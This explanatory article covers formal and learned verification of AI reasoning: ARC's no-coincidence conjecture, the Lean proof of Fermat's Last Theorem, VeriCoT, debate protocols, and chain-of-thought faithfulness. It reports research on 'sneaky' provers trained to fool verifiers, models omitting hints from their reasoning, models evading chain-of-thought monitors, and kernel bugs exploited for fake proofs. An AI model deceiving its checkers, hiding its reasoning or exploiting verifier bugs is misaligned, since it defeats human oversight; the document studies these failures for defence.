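These worst-case results concern finding explanations, not checking them. A researcher who finds a good circuit by luck or intuition still has a certificate. But finding a global circuit doesn't provide a quick way to check it, because the claim that it agrees with the network on every input is itself a universal claim.

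### Estimates that can be revised

Structureless errors are harmless in typical cases but ruinous in the worst case, so one response is to stop requiring worst-case guarantees. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose heuristic estimators, which take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess. A heuristic estimator treats two things as independent unless one of the arguments gives a reason not to.

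Suppose the three inputs to the twelve-clause network are fair coin tosses, and we want to estimate how often $x_1$ and $h_1$ are both 1. Each is 1 half the time, so a first estimate is ½ × ½ = ¼. This estimate leaves out the fact that $x_1$ is an input to $h_1$. When $x_1$ is 1, $h_1$ is 1 if at least one of the other two inputs is 1, which happens three-quarters of the time. Including this gives the correct value, ½ × ¾ = ⅜.

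Applying this method to the attention table would mean assuming that the leftovers have unrelated signs, and the predicted error would be close to the true one. Gross and colleagues suggest this method for dealing with structureless errors.

Heuristic estimates give up the soundness of proofs. A proof is valid whoever wrote it, but someone can push a heuristic estimate in a chosen direction by presenting only the arguments that favour it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give examples in which such cherry-picking keeps the estimate unreasonable for any finite number of arguments. They also leave open how to build a good estimator even for the probability that a circuit outputs 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search for rules that a good estimator should obey. Candidates from earlier work include linearity (the estimate for a sum should equal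 the sum of the estimates) and respect for proofs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Heuristic arguments would be of little use as certificates if important facts about networks were often true for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed, however, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why.

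*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. It has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

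This would be an astonishing accident. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and if the circuit scrambles its input like a random permutation, each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output. The probability that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, where the circuit has only 30 input bits, this is about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have the property. A circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones.

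The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and a string $\pi$, such that:

- if $C$ has the property $P$, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept

The first condition is ordinary completeness. The second is far weaker than soundness, because $V$ may accept circuits that lack the property as long as they are rare among random ones. Sometimes $V$ has to accept such circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ cases then matter, and the chance that $P$ holds is about $1/e$, or 37%. The circuits for which $P$ holds may have no other relevant structure, so $V$ would have to accept them based on this structure alone, and would then also accept the other 63%, for which $P$ fails.

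Requiring $V$ to reject every circuit without the property would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Given any circuit $D$ with $n$ inputs, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of $n$ bits and flips the last block unless $D$ outputs 1 on the first. An input that ends in zeros keeps those zeros only if $D$ outputs 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when $D$ is unsatisfiable. A fully sound verifier would therefore give short certificates of unsatisfiability. ARC's version is weaker and could be true even if NP and coNP differ.

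### The case for it and the doubts

The main argument for the conjecture is the intuition behind Gowers's principle. $P$ is so unlikely to arise by chance that a circuit with the property should have some structure that explains it, and it should be possible to describe that structure briefly. This is unusual evidence for a conjecture in complexity theory, and ARC reports that some researchers share the intuition and others don't.

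The conjecture also depends heavily on its exact wording. ARC first considered circuits that output a single bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. That version failed because many kinds of random circuit output a constant anyway, which leaves nothing to explain, and because a verifier could succeed without any explanation by testing a few random inputs. ARC acknowledges that a clever sampling method might trivialise the current version too, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. Jacob Hilton has said that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits turned out to have the property often, because the property would no longer be a coincidence.

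In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover argues that the principle should hold for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. No one has found a decisive counterexample, and a proof may be impossible. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

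Glauber De Bona proved in *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself with fewer wrongly accepted circuits. There is a limit to how fast the verifier can be as the error rate shrinks. If its running time grew only with the logarithm of the inverse error rate, we could make the error rate smaller than one divided by the number of circuits of a given size. The verifier would then wrongly accept no circuits, and NP would equal coNP.

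The guarantee also applies only to random circuits, and trained networks are not random. A verifier that satisfies the conjecture could still accept false claims about every trained network. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) considers random neural networks instead of reversible circuits, which is closer to the intended use but still doesn't cover trained networks.

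### From a conjecture to working estimators

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC has meanwhile turned to a more practical claim, which its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any type of network, some method of estimating a quantity from the weights is at least as good as testing random inputs, on average over random networks of that type.

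The method must never rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a network passes tests on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a billion. Ordinary sampling would suggest that it passes on nearly all of the billion. An estimator like ARC's would use the test results only to update its estimate for those 1,000 inputs, and would estimate the rest from the weights. This matters if a network might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

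The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm of this kind for networks of ordinary nodes with random weights. It tracks the statistical distribution of the activations from layer to layer and estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

Such an estimator would miss structure in trained networks, so it would need advice, much like the string $\pi$ in the conjecture. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be a serious warning sign.

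The advice may also be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, a short explanation might exist, but nobody could find it by studying the network. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms.

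## Certificates for written chains of reasoning

When a language model reasons in text, it produces a list of short steps, much like a certificate, and a checker can compare each step with the ones before it. The checker can test the steps in parallel with very little depth, but only if every statement is already a symbol and every valid inference is known. A chain of thought is ordinary prose, so someone has to translate it into symbols first.

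### Four steps and a missing word

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A benefit is available to any child under 21 who lives with a parent. A model is asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023 and answers yes in four steps. In the formulas, $b(x)$ is a person's birth year, $a(x)$ is their age in 2023, $H(x)$ means they live with a parent, and $Q(x)$ means they qualify.

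| | Step | Formula | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent | $b(c) = 2005 \land H(c)$ | the question |
| 2 | Charlie is at most 18 | $a(c) \leq 18$ | step 1 and $a(x) \leq 2023 - b(x)$ |
| 3 | Anyone aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | $\forall x\,[a(x) \leq 18 \land H(x) \to Q(x)]$ | the rule $\forall x\,[a(x) < 21 \land H(x) \to Q(x)]$ |
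| 4 | Charlie qualifies | $Q(c)$ | steps 1, 2 and 3 |

To check a step, a solver assumes that the step is false and looks for a contradiction with the lines the step relies on. For step 2, it assumes $a(c) \geq 19$. Combining this with $a(c) \leq 2023 - 2005$ gives $19 \leq 18$, so the step follows. For step 3, it assumes that somebody is 18 or younger, lives with a parent and doesn't qualify. That person is also under 21, which contradicts the rule. Step 4 applies step 3 to Charlie.

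Now suppose the official rule is that a child qualifies *only if* they are under 21 and live with a parent, so there might be further conditions, such as being at school. The arrow in the correct formula now points from $Q(x)$ to the two conditions, and step 3 no longer follows. But if the translator drops the word "only", it writes the same rule as before, and all four checks pass even though Charlie may not qualify.

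A better solver wouldn't help, because the formulas in the two cases are identical. The top row of Cook's table contains the input, and a checker can compare it with the real input bit by bit. The translated premises correspond to that row, but comparing them with English sentences takes judgement.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Mathematicians can avoid most of this translation by writing the whole argument in a formal language. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of "if $P$, then $Q$" is a function that turns any proof of $P$ into a proof of $Q$. When a proof applies this function to an expression, Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, works out the expression's type and checks that it is $P$. The result then has type $Q$. In the benefit example, step 4 would apply the function from step 3 to proofs of Charlie's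 age and living arrangements. Using a proof about Bob's age instead of Charlie's would cause a type error.

This scales to long proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic released a proof that Lean accepts. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote it in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the price of that many tokens from a comparable public model at $300,000.

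Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. That is roughly 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, partly because Wiles could cite deep theorems by other mathematicians, whereas the Lean proof had to prove the parts of them that it needed. About a fifth of the lines are exact copies of declarations that appear elsewhere in the proof. Compiling everything takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores.

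The agents worked on a platform that checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements the proof relied on were true. When the last gap closed on the evening of 17 August, every theorem had passed this local check, but the checks couldn't rule out theorems that depended on each other in a circle. The next morning, the team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform. A day later, it built them as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on an unproved statement or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

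The run also shows how much weaker informal review is than checking by a sound kernel, which accepts no proof of a false lemma. Before the agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. This caught several false statements, but some got through. After another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved, Claude rechecked it about an hour and a half before the end and found that the argument cancelled a multiplication that can't be cancelled. On a clock, the same mistake would be to conclude that 1 and 7 are equal because doubling either gives 2 o'clock.

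### What a reader still has to trust

The final statement is easy to check because it is one line about whole numbers. A tool called comparator confirmed that the proved statement matches one in a reference file that uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's community library. The statement uses none of the definitions introduced in the proof, so a bad one can't weaken it.

Anyone who wants to reuse a result from the middle does have to read the definitions. The project's documentation warns that its versions of famous theorems are restricted and that nobody should cite them as the general ones. According to the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee is that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For a claim such as "this network gives safe medical advice", most of the difficulty would be in writing the formal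 statement.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, that exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. He had produced it with AI assistance. According to the release notes from Lean (2026) for the repaired version, dated 28 July, a malicious program could use this bug to prove anything, even when a user checked the proof with comparator.

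Checking the proof with a second kernel should expose such a trick, but the fake proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nanoda is written in Rust and is one of several kernels listed by Lean (2026). That version included the check missing from the main kernel, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the main kernel because its developers had ported that part of the main kernel's code.

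Patrick Hulin had also found a less serious kernel bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) fixed the bug on 22 July. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then demonstrated another Lean bug, with a proof of the theorem that was only a few lines long and still passed checking.

None of this makes the long proof doubtful. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, compiled the proof himself and asked an agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The Next Web reports that there were about 100, and that they only defined shorthand for writing proofs. Anthropic reports that nanoda accepted every declaration, and a false proof could pass both an up-to-date nanoda and the main kernel only if each had a bug that accepted it. But the bugs matter for certificates in general, because AI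 systems are now good at finding them and a cheat could exploit them.

### Translating everyday reasoning

Few arguments outside mathematics are written in a formal language, so VeriCoT translates them automatically, as in the benefit example. A language model turns each step into a formula, and a solver tests whether the earlier lines imply or contradict it. If they do neither, the model proposes extra premises from the source text or common sense, and the solver tests the step again. A step fails if the model cannot translate it, if it contradicts the earlier lines, or if it still does not follow.

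Feng, Weir and colleagues tested this on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column follows from their other figures.

| Questions | Chains that pass | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Passing is strong evidence that the answer is right in the logic puzzles, whose rules are simple and explicit, but almost no evidence of that in biomedicine.

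The extra premises probably explain much of this. Without them, no more than 3.3% of the chains passed on any of the three sets, so nearly every successful check depends on them. But a premise can make almost any step pass. In the benefit example, the premise VeriCoT adds to support step 1 is identical to step 1. Feng, Weir and colleagues claim that their solver would find a contradiction if step 2 had wrongly put Charlie's age at 15 or less, but being at most 15 is consistent with being at most 18. The solver would instead find the step unsupported, and the model could then invent a premise to support it.

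As a safeguard, another language model judges whether each premise is acceptable. It rejected between 4% and 13% of the premises that supposedly came from the source text, and between 7% and 16% of the common-sense ones. Today's models are much better than the one tested and would presumably translate more accurately, but their translations would still be judgements that the solver can't check.

### Learning to recognise a bad step

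A developer could also train a verifier on examples of good and bad reasoning instead of using logic. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples this takes. In their simplest setting, each training example is a chain of reasoning with its first faulty step marked, and some verifier in a finite set $H$ is always right.

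A verifier that errs on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all chains has a chance of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of getting $m$ random examples right. Adding up this chance over every verifier in $H$ shows that, with

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, any verifier that fits them all has an error rate below $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe each verifier in $H$, then about 70,000 examples guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

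This guarantee applies only to chains from the same source as the examples, and using the verifier can make it invalid. A model that is told which step failed will change that step and try again. If each faulty attempt had an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of 100 would be accepted is about 63%. Revised chains may also differ from anything in the training data.

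VeriCoT's results show a mild version of this problem, even though it uses a solver. After the model revised its reasoning based on the failed checks, the share of logic-puzzle chains that passed rose from 45% to about 60%. Among the chains that passed, the share with correct answers fell from 94% to 90%, possibly in part because chains for harder puzzles were now passing. Overall accuracy also fell slightly.

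Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal that requires the verifier, on most problems, to reject every faulty chain, whatever its source. They find that the resources needed depend on how many correct solutions a problem has.

If a problem has only a few correct solutions, a teacher can list them all and treat every departure from them as a mistake. The number of training problems needed still grows only with $\ln |H|$. But a verifier trained this way rejects any valid solution that the teacher left out. It is also so strict that one can use it to generate solutions, by trying every possible next step until it accepts one. This search is feasible if each step sets one variable in a puzzle, but not if a step can be any sentence.

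If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random for each problem, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to $|H|$. This happens, for example, when all possible arguments fall into $|H|$ groups, exactly one group is faulty, and each verifier rejects a different group. Each correct example rules out only the verifier that rejects its group, so the learner has to see examples from most of the groups before it can tell which one is faulty, which is infeasible with $2^{1000}$ verifiers.

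Learning to check reasoning is far easier when the reasoning combines rules from a fixed list. With $n$ possible rules, there are $2^n$ verifiers, one for each set of rules that might be sound. The learner can accept only the rules it has seen in correct arguments, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$. Checking works much better for formal proofs than for everyday arguments, and a large part of the reason may be that formal proofs have this structure while everyday arguments mostly don't.

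### Teaching models to write checkable solutions

Developers can train the model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of improving the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and training the prover against the new verifier.

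The verifier became harder to fool as training went on. Human judges with limited time became more accurate on the helpful solutions but less accurate on the sneaky ones, so training improved the deception as well as the clarity of the explanations. The definition of soundness covers only provers from the same family of models, and the experiments tested a limited set of attacks. The verifier also gives one score to the whole solution, based on whether the final answer seems right, so a high score doesn't certify the individual steps.

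Training for clarity reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy in that experiment as about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by using two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator must rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, the two models together 56.9%, and their version of the original game 22.3%.

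That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. In their version of the original game, the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge might be another main cause of the low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, although the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

An accuracy of 57% also means the translator receives a wrong answer 43% of the time. In the game as Kim and Lee define it, the translator should make these answers as convincing as it can, but their training penalised it for making a wrong answer sound especially convincing. This seems wise, but it means their theorem about the game doesn't quite describe the system they trained.

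### Debate: two sides and one disputed step

Some steps have no formal test or answer key. Only people can judge whether a summary is fair, for instance, and a long argument may need thousands of such judgements. In a debate, one AI system defends an argument, another attacks it, and a human judge examines only the point where they disagree.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that works much like the twelve-clause network. The first debater writes out the whole computation, including a prediction of the human's judgement wherever the computation needs one. The second debater names one line that it believes is wrong. The judge checks that line against the lines it depends on, and asks a human at most a fixed number of questions. In the twelve-clause network, a random test would probably miss the false trace, but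 an opponent who has recomputed the trace can point to clause 9.

People don't always give the same judgement, so a second version uses probabilities. The first debater might predict that 70% of people would call a summary fair. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks enough people to test it. The number needed depends on how much small errors in the probabilities affect the final result, but not on the length of the argument. The honest debater in these protocols needs only polynomial computing time, whereas earlier theory had allowed it exponential time.

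The opponent must still be able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Suppose the debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits this into a million smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. The opponent can run a fast test which proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. It then knows that at least one of the million claims is false, but narrowing the dispute down to a specific factor would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

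In this case the opponent could show the judge the fast test. An argument made of human judgements may have no fast test. Without one, the opponent can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about an argument that has none.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds to this problem. The second debater assigns a probability to each smaller claim instead of having to find the flaw, and the first debater has to pick one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the second debater could assign every claim a probability of 99.9999%. A million such probabilities, multiplied as if they were independent, give only about 37%, so the argument as a whole remains unconvincing. The first debater can't improve its position unless it can show which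 probabilities are wrong, so it no longer benefits from a flaw that it can't locate itself.

The guarantee requires that some argument for the true answer be stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities for its parts wouldn't change the conclusion much. It therefore doesn't apply when every honest argument is long and fragile. An argument with several independent lines of evidence can be stable, but a chain of 29,511 theorems in which every one is essential probably can't, since a tiny doubt about each adds up to a large doubt about the last.

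### A valid argument may not be the real one

Even a flawless argument doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately exclude the prover's actual reasoning from their notion of legibility. Kim and Lee report that their translator is "faithful" 99.8% of the time, meaning that its final answer matches the solver's. The translator writes the explanation afterwards, and the solver may have reached its answer differently.

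In research on chains of thought, "faithful" usually means that the text reflects what led to the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they often change something that should matter and see whether the text mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The other chains gave different reasons for the answer, and a step-by-step check might find nothing wrong with them.

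In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible justification each time. This pattern appeared in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

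The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ widely because the tests measure different failures. A model can answer swapped questions without contradicting itself and still fail to mention a hint that influenced its answer. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

A model can most easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning when it can use the hint within a single forward pass. If a task is too long for one pass, the model has to write down the intermediate results in some form. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When the hidden task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models could conceal it from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

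OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) adds that monitors reading the chain of thought detect misbehaviour better than those that see only actions and final outputs, and that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. These results are encouraging for oversight, but detection rates on particular tests are much weaker than soundness.

### Checking steps from the inside

If the text can omit what mattered, a verifier could examine the computation behind it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (October 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and proceeded in four stages:

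1. They replaced the model's blocks of ordinary nodes with transcoders, which imitate those blocks using a list of features like a crosscoder's.
2. For each written step, they traced which features influenced one another and the output. This gives a graph of the computation behind that step.
3. They summarised each graph with statistics such as its size, its density and the strength of its connections.
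4. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

They then compared the classifier's scores within random pairs of one correct and one incorrect step. On synthetic arithmetic, the incorrect step scored as more suspicious in about 92% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was about 76% for Boolean logic and 70% for school mathematics problems.

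The graphs can also help explain an error. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied before finishing an addition inside brackets. When the researchers switched off an active feature associated with multiplication, the model did the operations in the right order. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspected cause changed the result.

The classifier still isn't a certificate checker, because it only gives a probability and a wrong step can have a graph that looks normal. It also predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the text describes the computation. The patterns that indicated errors in arithmetic differed from those in logic, and a classifier trained on one kind of task did considerably worse on the others. Applying this method to legal or medical reasoning would first require a large set of such steps with the errors marked.
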